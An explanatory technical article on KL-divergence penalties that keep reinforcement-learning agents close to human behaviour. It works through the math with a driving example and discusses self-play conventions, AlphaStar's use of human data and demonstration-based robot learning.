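# KL Penalties Toward Human Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning: Exploration, Human Modelling and Coordination with People

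## What a penalty for departing from human behaviour does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome, such as +1 for winning a game of chess or −1 for a collision. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, to increase its expected total reward. An agent can become very strong at chess this way without seeing a single human game, and it may end up playing moves that a person would find bizarre.

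Designers can discourage an agent from behaving unlike people by building a model of human behaviour from recorded data and subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows as its policy moves away from the model. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained with such a penalty, as did many robots. Later researchers used the same kind of penalty to predict human moves in chess and Go, and to build agents that play or drive alongside people. The formula is nearly the same in each case, but the reasons for using it differ, so different evidence is needed to show that it worked.

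### From recorded behaviour to a penalty

The model of human behaviour usually comes from behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning. Behavioural cloning trains a neural network τ to give high probability to the action a person took in each recorded situation, by minimising the sum of −log τ(a|s) over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) fitted clones to as little as ten minutes of human driving and froze them before starting reinforcement learning. A frozen clone used in this way is called the anchor policy.

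The main reason not to use the clone itself as the agent is that clones tend to perform worse than the people they copy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes this for chess, Go and the seven-player board game Diplomacy. A penalty lets the agent depart from the clone where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

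The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy π and the anchor:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The sum runs over the available actions and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the agent puts probability on actions to which the anchor gives little. The agent then maximises

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

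where the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent gives up to stay near the anchor. At zero there is no penalty.

For a single decision the best policy has an exact formula. Write Q(a) for the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a. The task is to maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), with the probabilities adding up to one. Attaching a multiplier μ to that constraint and setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

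Q(a) − λ · log( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ − μ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every action, so they affect only the overall scale. Solving for π(a) leaves

π(a) = τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that rises exponentially with the action's value. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that this maximum is unique, and that an anchor with some probability on every action leads to a policy with some probability on every action.

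Q and λ enter the formula only as the ratio Q/λ. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ must also be multiplied by ten to have the same effect, so a weight of 0.1 can have very different effects in two studies with different reward scales. In a game of many moves, the formula still holds at each decision, provided that Q includes later penalties as well as later rewards. Training a large neural network usually approximates this solution through many small adjustments instead of computing it directly.

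### A driver with four options

Suppose a driver can keep right, keep left, stop, or make an unfamiliar manoeuvre that is better than all three. In the simulator where the agent trains, keeping left and keeping right work equally well. People almost always keep right, and they try the manoeuvre one time in a thousand.

| Action | People (τ) | Value (Q) | Agent at λ = 0.5 | Agent at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
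| Keep right | 90.0% | 1 | 95.9% | 3.9% |
| Keep left | 2.0% | 1 | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Stop | 7.9% | 0 | 1.1% | about 0% |
| Unfamiliar manoeuvre | 0.1% | 2 | 0.8% | 96.0% |

In the top two rows, people keep right 45 times as often as they keep left, and the agent does the same at both settings. It would do so at any λ above zero, because the two actions have equal values and the exponential factors cancel. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out the same property in language-model training, where two equally correct answers keep the ratio they had under the starting model. So a penalty too weak to noticeably reduce the agent's reward can still determine which of several equally good options it takes. An anchor can therefore select a convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways to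 coordinate.

The bottom row shows that at λ = 0.5 the agent makes the manoeuvre less than one time in a hundred, even though it is worth twice as much as keeping right. In general, an action that people take k times less often than another must be worth λ · log k more before the agent takes the two equally often. Here k is 900 and log k is 6.8, so at λ = 0.5 the manoeuvre would need to be worth 3.4 more than keeping right, but it is worth only 1 more. The agent prefers the manoeuvre only when λ is below about 0.15. The penalty is the same whether an action is rare because it is foolish or because people haven't thought of it.

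The penalty also depends heavily on how well the clone estimates rare events. If the clone gives a manoeuvre a probability of one in a thousand, a driver who always makes it incurs a divergence of log(1/0.001), about 6.9. If the clone's estimate were one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8, and at zero it would be infinite. Few datasets could reveal which of these estimates is right. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment on a related failure. The experimenters held a cloned policy's average action fixed, at a quality of 60 per cent of the optimum, and progressively narrowed the clone's distribution around that action. The penalty and the training gradients exploded, and learning slowed or collapsed.

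### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. The version used so far, KL(π ‖ τ), is called reverse KL, and KL(τ ‖ π) is called forward KL. These names vary between papers. For example, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, use "reversed" for what most recent papers call forward. Reverse KL averages over the agent's actions, so it penalises the agent for taking actions that people rarely take, while forward KL averages over people's actions, so it penalises the agent for dropping actions that people often take.

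For a driver who always keeps right, the reverse divergence is log(1/0.9), only 0.105, because people usually keep right too. The forward divergence is infinite, because people sometimes stop and this driver never does. A driver who makes the manoeuvre half the time and otherwise behaves like a person has a reverse divergence of about 2.76 and a forward divergence of about 0.69. This driver gains about 0.54 in expected reward over one who simply copies people. At λ = 0.5, the reverse penalty of 1.38 exceeds that gain, while the forward penalty of 0.34 is smaller than it.

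The best policies differ accordingly. For forward KL, Grill and colleagues give the solution as

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / ( α − Q(a) )

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the driving example at λ = 0.5 this comes to about 45 per cent keeping right, 1 per cent keeping left, 2 per cent stopping and 52 per cent making the manoeuvre. With reverse KL at the same weight the manoeuvre had 0.8 per cent. The ratio of right to left is again 45 to 1.

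Forward KL is also closely related to behavioural cloning. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) splits the objective into the expected reward plus λ · Σ τ(a) log π(a), and the added term is the behavioural-cloning objective with the anchor's choices in place of recorded ones. The gradients in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) imply that forward KL pushes each action's score by the difference between the agent's probability and the anchor's. With reverse KL, the push has the agent's own probability as a factor, so it fades for actions that the agent has almost stopped taking.

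GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in training with a reward, coverage depends mainly on the penalty weight and on the scale of the rewards relative to the anchor's probabilities. The summary often given in textbooks, that reverse KL seeks a single mode and forward KL covers them all, therefore does not carry over simply to this setting. The driver example is consistent with this. At λ = 0.1 the manoeuvre has a probability of 96 per cent under reverse KL and about 90 per cent under forward KL, so both policies are concentrated and the direction of the KL matters much less than it did at λ = 0.5.

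Cornelisse and colleagues penalise forward KL, while Bakhtin and colleagues penalise reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL when training a language model on mathematics. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used one direction in chess and Go and the other in Diplomacy, and did not find the exact form critical. That seems right as long as each study tunes λ for its own penalty, but it would be a mistake to carry a weight over from one direction to the other.

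### Penalties that look the same and are not

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms contain a KL term that keeps each update small by penalising distance from the agent's own previous policy, not from human behaviour. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) uses one because an agent that trains against itself faces an opponent that keeps changing, and abrupt updates make this worse.

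A penalty toward the agent's previous policy slows change in the policy but does not limit how far it can eventually move. Suppose the driver starts as a perfect copy of people and then makes repeated updates, each with a penalty of weight 0.5 toward its previous policy. If the values stay fixed, each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(Q/0.5). Five updates multiply them by exp(Q/0.1), which matches the λ = 0.1 column of the table, and the driver makes the manoeuvre 96 per cent of the time. If the penalty is instead always toward the human policy, with the same weight, the figure stays at 0.8 per cent however long training lasts. If the driver starts from random behaviour, a penalty toward its previous policy contains no information about people.

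Language-model training often uses both kinds together. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty for moving away from the fixed starting model and a limit on how far the agent can move from its current policy. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from exploiting flaws in the reward, and the limit is meant to keep training stable. As the current policy drifts from the starting model, fewer policies are close to both.

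Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and a bonus for it keeps the agent trying different things. Up to a constant, this bonus is equivalent to a reverse KL penalty toward an anchor that gives every action the same probability. With that anchor and a weight of 0.5, the driver makes the manoeuvre 78 per cent of the time and keeps right and left 10.5 per cent of the time each. The human preference for the right disappears because the objective doesn't include it.

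An entropy bonus can even weaken a human anchor when a designer uses both. Ota and colleagues give the combined solution for an entropy weight α and a KL weight β; with the human anchor in the place of their previous policy it reads

π(a) ∝ exp( ( Q(a) + β · log τ(a) ) / ( α + β ) )

If the two weights are equal, the ratio of right to left falls from 45 to the square root of 45, or about 6.7.

### Why self-play can miss human conventions

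Self-play trains an agent in games with or against copies of itself. It needs no human data, and it gives the agent partners or opponents whose skill grows with its own. The agent and its copies can also develop conventions that nobody else uses.

Driving on one side of the road is the standard case. Two cars pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. Each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, because no driver gains by changing sides alone. Both earn the same reward, so chance events early in training decide which one the agents learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten agents to reach their goals in a small grid world with traffic. Separate training runs produced two incompatible conventions, one for each side of the road. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with and worse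 with agents from a run that had learned the other convention. Cornelisse and colleagues remark that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may also learn to drive in reverse or sideways. Language is the extreme case, since nothing steers agents that invent their own signals toward English.

A light human anchor is enough to make the agent keep right only while both sides are equally good, and in self-play they do not stay equal. Suppose a meeting is worth 1 if both cars choose the same side and 0 otherwise. At the start the copies choose at random, so left and right have the same value and the anchor's 45-to-1 ratio tips the agent to the right. Its copies follow, and soon keeping right has the higher value as well. But if the copies have already settled on the left, keeping right is worth 0. At λ = 0.1 the agent then prefers left by about 490 to 1 despite the anchor. At λ = 0.5 it still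 prefers right by about 6 to 1 and can lead the group back. The preference switches near λ = 0.26. A light penalty therefore works best from the beginning of training.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for a simple learning rule, in games where a convention earns more reward the more closely one's partner follows it. Starting the agents off with a few observed human actions never reduces, and can enlarge, the set of starting points from which they reach the convention behind those actions. In their experiments, they added the log-likelihood of a small set of recorded actions to the reward objective, which acts much like a forward KL penalty but needs no separate clone. The agents then found the right convention far more often than with self-play alone, in cases where there were too few data for cloning alone to work.

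This problem largely does not arise in chess and Go. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria are interchangeable, so a strategy from one does just as well, in expectation, against a strategy from another. An agent that has converged in self-play will not lose on average in a balanced game, however its opponent plays. This guarantee requires the game to be both two-player and zero-sum. Diplomacy is zero-sum, but it has seven players, who must support one another's moves to make progress. DORA, an earlier agent trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but Bakhtin and colleagues report that it played poorly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself.

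Human-like play is useful even in chess. Jacob and colleagues observe that people find it hard to understand and learn from superhuman programs whose moves look alien to them. This is a reason to model people, but it doesn't cast doubt on self-play as a way to produce a strong opponent.

### Two purposes and the evidence for each

Bakhtin and colleagues distinguish two uses of KL penalties toward human behaviour. Earlier work, including AlphaStar and work in robotics, typically used them to aid exploration and improve sample efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. The Diplomacy agents of 2022 used the penalty to model human players and coordinate with them. Lerer and Peysakhovich drew a similar distinction in 2019 between demonstrations that speed up learning and demonstrations that select among equilibria that look equivalent in training but differ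 afterwards.

In exploration, the penalty helps the agent find reward. An agent that begins at random may need millions of attempts before it first wins a game or picks up an object, and until it succeeds it has nothing to learn from. Staying near human behaviour takes it to situations where success is within reach. Once it gets there, resembling people has no further value, and a designer may reasonably reduce λ to zero. Researchers can test the benefit without human participants by training the same agent with and without the penalty, then comparing how much experience each version needs to reach a given level or how strong each is at the end.

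When the goal is to model people, the policy should resemble them. The basic test is human prediction accuracy, which is how often the policy's most probable action matches what a person did in data held out from training. If the anchor in the driving example matches people exactly, the agent at λ = 0.5 predicts their actions correctly 90 per cent of the time. The agent at λ = 0.1 earns more reward but is correct only 0.1 per cent of the time. The measure is coarse, since a driver who always keeps right would also score 90 per cent. Cross-entropy is a useful supplement because it is calculated from the probability the policy gives to every action people took.

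Coordinating with people takes more than predicting what they will do. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a good partner should play something close to a best response to people, the policy that earns the most reward given what they do, and this can differ from what people would do themselves. Direct evidence of coordination comes from tests with live people. Many studies instead use a human proxy, such as a cloned policy or a replayed driving log, and a replayed car cannot brake or give way when the agent does something odd. An agent that scores well among people may fit in with them, or it may just be good at the game. Comparing it with an agent of similar strength trained without the human anchor helps distinguish the two.

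## AlphaStar and exploration in StarCraft II

AlphaStar is the best-known agent whose designers used a KL penalty toward human behaviour to help it explore. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to play StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all the other's buildings. Both players act at the same time, and neither can see the other's units except near their own. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar became the first agent to reach Grandmaster, the top league, in the full game. Its training also used human data in several other ways, so we can't tell from the final result alone how much the penalty contributed.

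### Why random exploration fails

At each step, AlphaStar chooses one of several hundred types of action, the units that will carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before observing the game again. Together these make about 10^26 possible choices. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. The reward comes only at the end and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

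As a rough calculation, suppose an opening requires 20 particular types of action in a row. An agent choosing at random among 300 types would get all 20 right less than once in 10^49 games, even if it didn't also have to choose the right units and targets. An agent that imitates people, and makes the right choice half the time at each step, would succeed about once in a million games. AlphaStar's training system ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent, so the imitating agent would play the opening about once in every 65 rounds of matches.

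Exploration remains difficult after an agent has learned to win. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so reinforcement learning will steer it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth building, it would have to get a long sequence of actions right by chance, both building them and using them well.

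### From human replays to league training

Vinyals and colleagues started with 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22 per cent of the ratings. They used behavioural cloning to train a neural network for each of the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg. Each network's input was everything the player had observed and done so far in the game. They then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This raised the win rate against Elite, a computer opponent built into the game, from 87 to 96 per cent when both sides played Protoss. Before any reinforcement learning, the agents were better than 84 per cent of ranked human players.

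Fine-tuning on winners makes sense when the goal is strength, but the resulting policy models very good players when they play well. A more accurate model of players in general can be a weaker player. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game. A small network was trained increasingly on wins by higher-ranked players and on the outputs of a larger network. It then won 69.7 per cent of its games in a benchmark, compared with 45.4 per cent for a larger network without this extra training. The larger network nevertheless predicted held-out human inputs slightly better overall.

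AlphaStar's reinforcement learning started from the supervised policy. The training objective combined the result of each game, a KL penalty toward a fixed copy of that policy, and a standard entropy bonus. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the penalty as a form of distillation, used throughout self-play "to bias exploration towards human strategies". Distillation trains one network to match another's outputs, usually by minimising forward KL. If AlphaStar used forward KL, the penalty mainly discouraged the agent from dropping common human choices, which would help keep many human strategies in use.

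The choice between ground units and aircraft shows what a penalty can add to a human starting point. Suppose this is a single decision and people choose aircraft in 10 per cent of games. The agent currently wins 60 per cent of its games with ground units and 40 per cent with aircraft, because it has practised less with aircraft. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, ground units are worth 0.2 and aircraft −0.2. Without a penalty, the best policy never builds aircraft, so the agent stops learning to use them. With forward KL and a penalty weight λ of 0.2, the best policy still builds them in 3.4 per cent of games, or about 550 out of every 16,000.

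If practice then raises the win rate with aircraft to 70 per cent, they become the better choice and the agent builds them in 32 per cent of games. An agent with the same skill but no penalty would build them every time. The penalty keeps the agent practising a neglected strategy long enough to improve at it, but also slows the switch to that strategy once it is the best one. In the real game, the agent faces this choice over thousands of steps, and the values keep changing as its opponents learn.

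Those opponents came from what Vinyals and colleagues call a league, which included frozen copies of past agents. Ordinary self-play can go in circles, with a new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one that the agent has forgotten how to counter. The league's main agents, one for each race, played 35 per cent of their games in self-play and half against past players, facing the ones they struggled against more often. Most of the remaining games were against old opponents they could no longer beat.

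The league also included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Some of them periodically restarted from the supervised policy, which gave the league another source of human strategies. In all, 12 agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 Google TPU chips, and produced almost 900 players.

### The strategy statistic z

AlphaStar had a second way of preserving human strategies during reinforcement learning. Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary of the player's strategy, which they call z, from each human replay. It contains the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed) and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z as an input during supervised learning, but the researchers set it to zero in 10 per cent of cases. The network therefore learned to follow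 the strategy in z and also to play when none was given.

During league training, the main agents often received a z sampled at random from human games, along with extra rewards for following it, which Vinyals and colleagues call pseudo-rewards because they are separate from winning. One is based on the edit distance between the requested build order and the agent's actual one, which is the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The other is based on the Hamming distance between the requested and actual records of what appeared in the game, which is the number of entries that differ. Each type of pseudo-reward was active 25 per cent of the time.

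The KL penalty and z both draw on human games. The penalty compares the agent's action probabilities with those of a cloned human policy at every step, including small decisions such as where to move a unit. It sets no target for the game as a whole and gives little weight to strategies that people seldom use. With z, the agent can be assigned a rare human strategy for an entire game and earn reward for completing it, however it handles the individual steps. Choosing what to put in z required knowledge of StarCraft. A KL penalty needs only a cloned policy, although training AlphaStar's required a large collection of replays.

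### How much each use of human data contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested these components in a smaller experiment. They gave each version of the agent an Elo rating. A larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated player is more likely to win, and a bot that never acts has a rating of zero.

| Version of the agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
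| Supervised learning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the supervised policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

The agent with no human data was weaker than the game's built-in Very Easy opponent, which scored 418. Starting from the supervised policy made the largest difference, 871 points. Reinforcement learning from that starting point improved on the supervised agent by only 84 points, and adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380. Under the researchers' rating formula, a player with a 380-point advantage would win about 83 per cent of games, and one with an 84-point advantage about 58 per cent. Adding both types of exploiter to the league raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gain of 284 points, which is smaller than the gain from the penalty.

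The researchers added the components one after another, so the 380 points measure what the penalty contributes to an agent that already starts from human play and does not use z. Adding z afterwards contributed 140 points. If they had added z first, it might have contributed more and the penalty less, since both preserve human strategies. The results also do not show whether the penalty would help an agent that starts from random behaviour.

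All the versions played Protoss against Protoss on one map, in a league of only main agents. Reinforcement learning stopped after 10^10 steps. In the full run, each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or about 1.9 × 10^11 steps, counting replayed steps each time. The experiment therefore shows that human data helped greatly when training lasted roughly a tenth to a twentieth as many steps as in the full run. An agent without human data might have partly caught up with more training, though it was far behind, with a rating of 149.

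The experiment also does not show that the anchor has to be human. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simulated drones with a penalty toward an earlier version of their own policy. Without the penalty, their win rate stayed just above zero. It rose above 50 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.0001, but performance collapsed with a weight of 0.01. Like AlphaStar, the drones started from a policy that could already play and needed some pressure to keep their existing skills. In StarCraft, human replays were a convenient source of such a policy.

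No StarCraft study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test of AlphaStar's penalty. Janati and colleagues come closest to reusing the method. They cloned play from about 840,000 replays, then used self-play with a KL penalty toward the supervised policy. Their smaller agent won 240 of 244 games against fourteen earlier agents, all of which had a built-in reaction delay that it lacked. It also won all 68 games against an opponent without the delay. These results are strong for the whole method, but they do not separate the penalty's effect from that of the other stages of training.

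### Results against people

The full AlphaStar agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The agents received no z in these games and chose their own strategies.

| Race | Supervised rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the European server. Each played only 30 games at the final stage, starting from a rating based on its earlier games. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study it over repeated games. The ratings therefore measure its strength against players meeting it for the first time. Vinyals and colleagues note that they do not directly measure how easily a prepared opponent could exploit it.

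Vinyals and colleagues said they used human data "to aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity throughout training". They evaluated the agent's strength, which fits that purpose. They did not report the final agent's human prediction accuracy, so their results do not show whether the penalty kept it predictive of human play. One-on-one StarCraft matches involve no cooperation, and the study did not test the agent as a partner.

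Comments from professional players suggest that the final agent was not especially human-like. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, in a statement DeepMind published, described its strategies and style as "entirely its own" and its gameplay as "unimaginably unusual". Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz also thought its strategies differed from those of human players. These are impressions, and an agent with unusual strategies could still handle most individual actions as a person would. But they are a reason not to assume that an agent trained with a human KL penalty will play like a human.

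Vinyals and colleagues give two hints that the human data had a wider role. One is that they also used it to encourage robust behaviour against the strategies people were likely to play, which treats human games as information about future opponents. They did not separately test whether this worked, although AlphaStar's wins against people on Battle.net are consistent with it.

The other hint concerns AlphaStar's interface, which let it select any combination of its units anywhere on the map and aim at points outside its camera view more precisely than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior". Here, resembling people would have been useful in itself, since it made the contest fairer. The evidence is the judgement of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, that AlphaStar's control did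 not feel superhuman. Comparing agents with and without the penalty could have tested the explanation, but the paper reports no such comparison for these abilities.

### Strong agents without human data

Other agents have become very strong in adversarial games without imitating people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started with random play and the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. Like StarCraft, these games end in a win, loss or draw, but players see the whole board and choose from far fewer moves. AlphaZero could also use the rules to search ahead before each move.

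Stratego is closer to StarCraft because each player arranges an army of pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see. DeepMind (2022) reported that its agent DeepNash learned the game from scratch by playing itself and reached an all-time top-three ranking on a major online platform. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, then produced a far stronger agent for a few thousand dollars, while earlier projects had spent millions on the game.

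Their agent, Ataraxos, beat the four-time Stratego world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Niemeijer knew that the agent's strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses over the 20 games, an opportunity AlphaStar's anonymous opponents did not have. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the system also outperformed top players in other strategic games.

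The method behind Ataraxos uses a KL penalty only toward the agent's own previous policy. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained without any KL penalty. Generals.io is a simple real-time strategy game in which players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, with most of the map hidden. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It then ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month test and beat the player the community regards as the best ever, 189 games to 67.

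Straka and colleagues faced a milder version of AlphaStar's exploration problem. On a full-size map, an agent playing at random rarely captures the enemy base, so it has almost nothing to learn from. They solved this with a curriculum that started the two bases between 2 and 6 cells apart, where even random moves sometimes win, and moved them farther apart in stages until they were at least 17 cells apart. The agent advanced to the next stage when it could win at least 60 per cent of 512 games against an opponent moving at random. They also tried pulling the agent toward several hand-written strategies in place of an entropy bonus, and saw no improvement.

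The best earlier learning agent for Generals.io started from clones of expert players and used reward shaping, which gives extra rewards for progress during the game. The new agent beat it in 22 of 23 games, losing the other to a connection failure. The new agent also had a different network and a much faster simulator, so this result does not show that cloning held the earlier one back. In a more controlled experiment, agents trained with reward shaping led those trained without it by an average of 150 Elo points after 24 hours, but by 90 after 48 hours. If the benefit of human data shrinks in a similar way, a short experiment like AlphaStar's would overstate its value in a longer run.

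Designers can also supply human knowledge without recorded games. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman level at the team video game Dota 2, used no human demonstrations, but its designers wrote detailed rewards for progress during the game and simplified some of the rules. The Generals.io curriculum needed less knowledge, but its designers still had to notice that placing the bases close together would make the game learnable.

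These results make it hard to argue that top-level play requires human data in all games with hidden information, or in all real-time strategy games. StarCraft is still much harder to explore than Generals.io, where an agent has at most 4,761 choices per turn and a single graphics processor can simulate over 40 million turns a second. DeepMind said in 2019 that an agent would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies in StarCraft without prior knowledge. The agent's rating of 149 supports this for the training budget tested, but the paper describes no curriculum of easier games for that agent. Human data is most clearly needed for strength when random play almost never reaches a reward and the designers have neither an easier version of the task nor enough computing power to make up for it.

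## Learning faster from demonstrations in robotics and Minecraft

A robot learning to stack blocks has the same exploration problem as AlphaStar, because random movements almost never earn a reward. Unlike AlphaStar, it can't practise 16,000 times at once, and every failed attempt on a physical robot takes time. To shorten this practice, researchers use recorded behaviour. Some methods add an explicit KL term, and others use a loss with a similar effect.

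### An imitation loss with a filter

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm with the help of 100 demonstrations, which people recorded by controlling the arm in virtual reality. The arm's policy picks one exact action π(s) in each situation s, so there are no probabilities to compare. The researchers instead penalised the squared distance from the demonstrated actions:

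Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

This loss is closely related to a KL term, though it isn't one. If the robot and the demonstrator each chose actions from a bell curve of the same fixed width σ, the KL divergence between the two curves, in either direction, would be the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Unlike AlphaStar's penalty, which applied wherever the agent went, this loss covers only the situations in the recordings.

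On its own, the loss would keep making the robot imitate the demonstrations, which were often poor. In a task of sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The researchers therefore added a filter that uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the value Q of each action. The loss includes a demonstrated action only if its estimated value is higher than that of the robot's own choice. As the robot improves, the filter excludes more of the demonstrated actions.

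The comparison method used hindsight experience replay without demonstrations. This technique learns from failed attempts by treating the place where an object ended up as if it had been the goal. With demonstrations added, the arm learned block pushing four times as fast and puck sliding twice as fast. It also learned to pick up a block and hold it at a target in the air, which it never learned with the comparison method.

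Stacking was harder. In the table, "final" means the agent earns a reward only when every block is in place, and "step" means it also earns one for each block placed. Some training attempts in the second column began partway through a demonstration.

| Task and reward | Imitation loss and filter | Same, with mid-demonstration starts | Cloning only | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, final | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
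| 3 blocks, final | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, final | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | – | – |

The results for four blocks come from two training runs per method and those for six blocks from one, so the exact percentages mean little. The gap on three blocks, 99 per cent against 1 per cent over five runs, is much more convincing. Without the imitation loss, the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never succeeded at the longer tasks. The filter sped up learning with three blocks but had mixed results with more. Nair and colleagues suggest that the step reward made the robot depend less on the demonstrations, so flaws in the demonstrations did less damage.

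### From logged data to live practice

*Keep Doing What Worked* (Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues, 2020) used an explicit KL term for a different reason. Its agent learned offline from a fixed log of past attempts, so it did not explore. In this setting, the critic has to estimate the value of actions that are missing from the log. Some estimates will be too high, and an agent that maximises value will pick those actions. A live agent would try them and correct the estimates, but an offline agent cannot.

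The researchers set an upper limit on the average KL(π ‖ τ) over the logged situations. The best policy still has the form τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, and the algorithm finds the λ that meets the limit.

A clone of a whole log makes a poor anchor if the log mixes good and bad attempts, so Siegel and colleagues fitted their anchor only to the better actions. For each logged action, they added the rewards over the next stretch of the recording to the estimated value of the situation at its end. They kept the action if this total was at least as high as the current policy's expected total from the same starting point. As the policy improves, fewer actions pass this test, and the anchor narrows to the best behaviour in the log.

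The logs came from earlier reinforcement learning, not from people, so the results tell us more about the method than about the value of human data. In simulation, an anchor fitted to the whole log helped an arm learn seven block-handling tasks, but it was too broad for the hardest ones because lifting a block and stacking it require conflicting actions. The filtered anchor worked well on all seven. On a physical arm, the filtered anchor let the agent relearn the tasks in under 12 hours, compared with more than 200 hours of original training. Those 12 hours don't include the roughly two weeks of robot time that produced the log, so the method saves this much time only for a laboratory that already has such a log.

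Often a robot should start by learning from logged data and then keep practising. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that an explicit anchor causes trouble once the practice begins, because the algorithm must keep refitting the anchor to describe the new attempts as well as the old ones. In a simulated running task, the fit got worse as new data arrived and the agent improved only slowly, probably because the constraint held it to an inaccurate model.

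Their algorithm, advantage weighted actor critic (AWAC), avoids fitting an anchor. It trains the policy to maximise

Σ log π(a|s) · exp( A(s,a) / λ )

over all stored situations and actions. The advantage A(s,a) is how much better the critic expects an action to be than the policy's average choice. This is behavioural cloning with weights: at λ = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of −1. The formula still comes from a KL constraint. Under a limit on reverse KL, the best policy is the stored behaviour multiplied by exp(A/λ), and fitting a network to that policy with forward KL gives the weighted sum. The constraint is therefore implicit, and nobody has to compute a divergence from an anchor.

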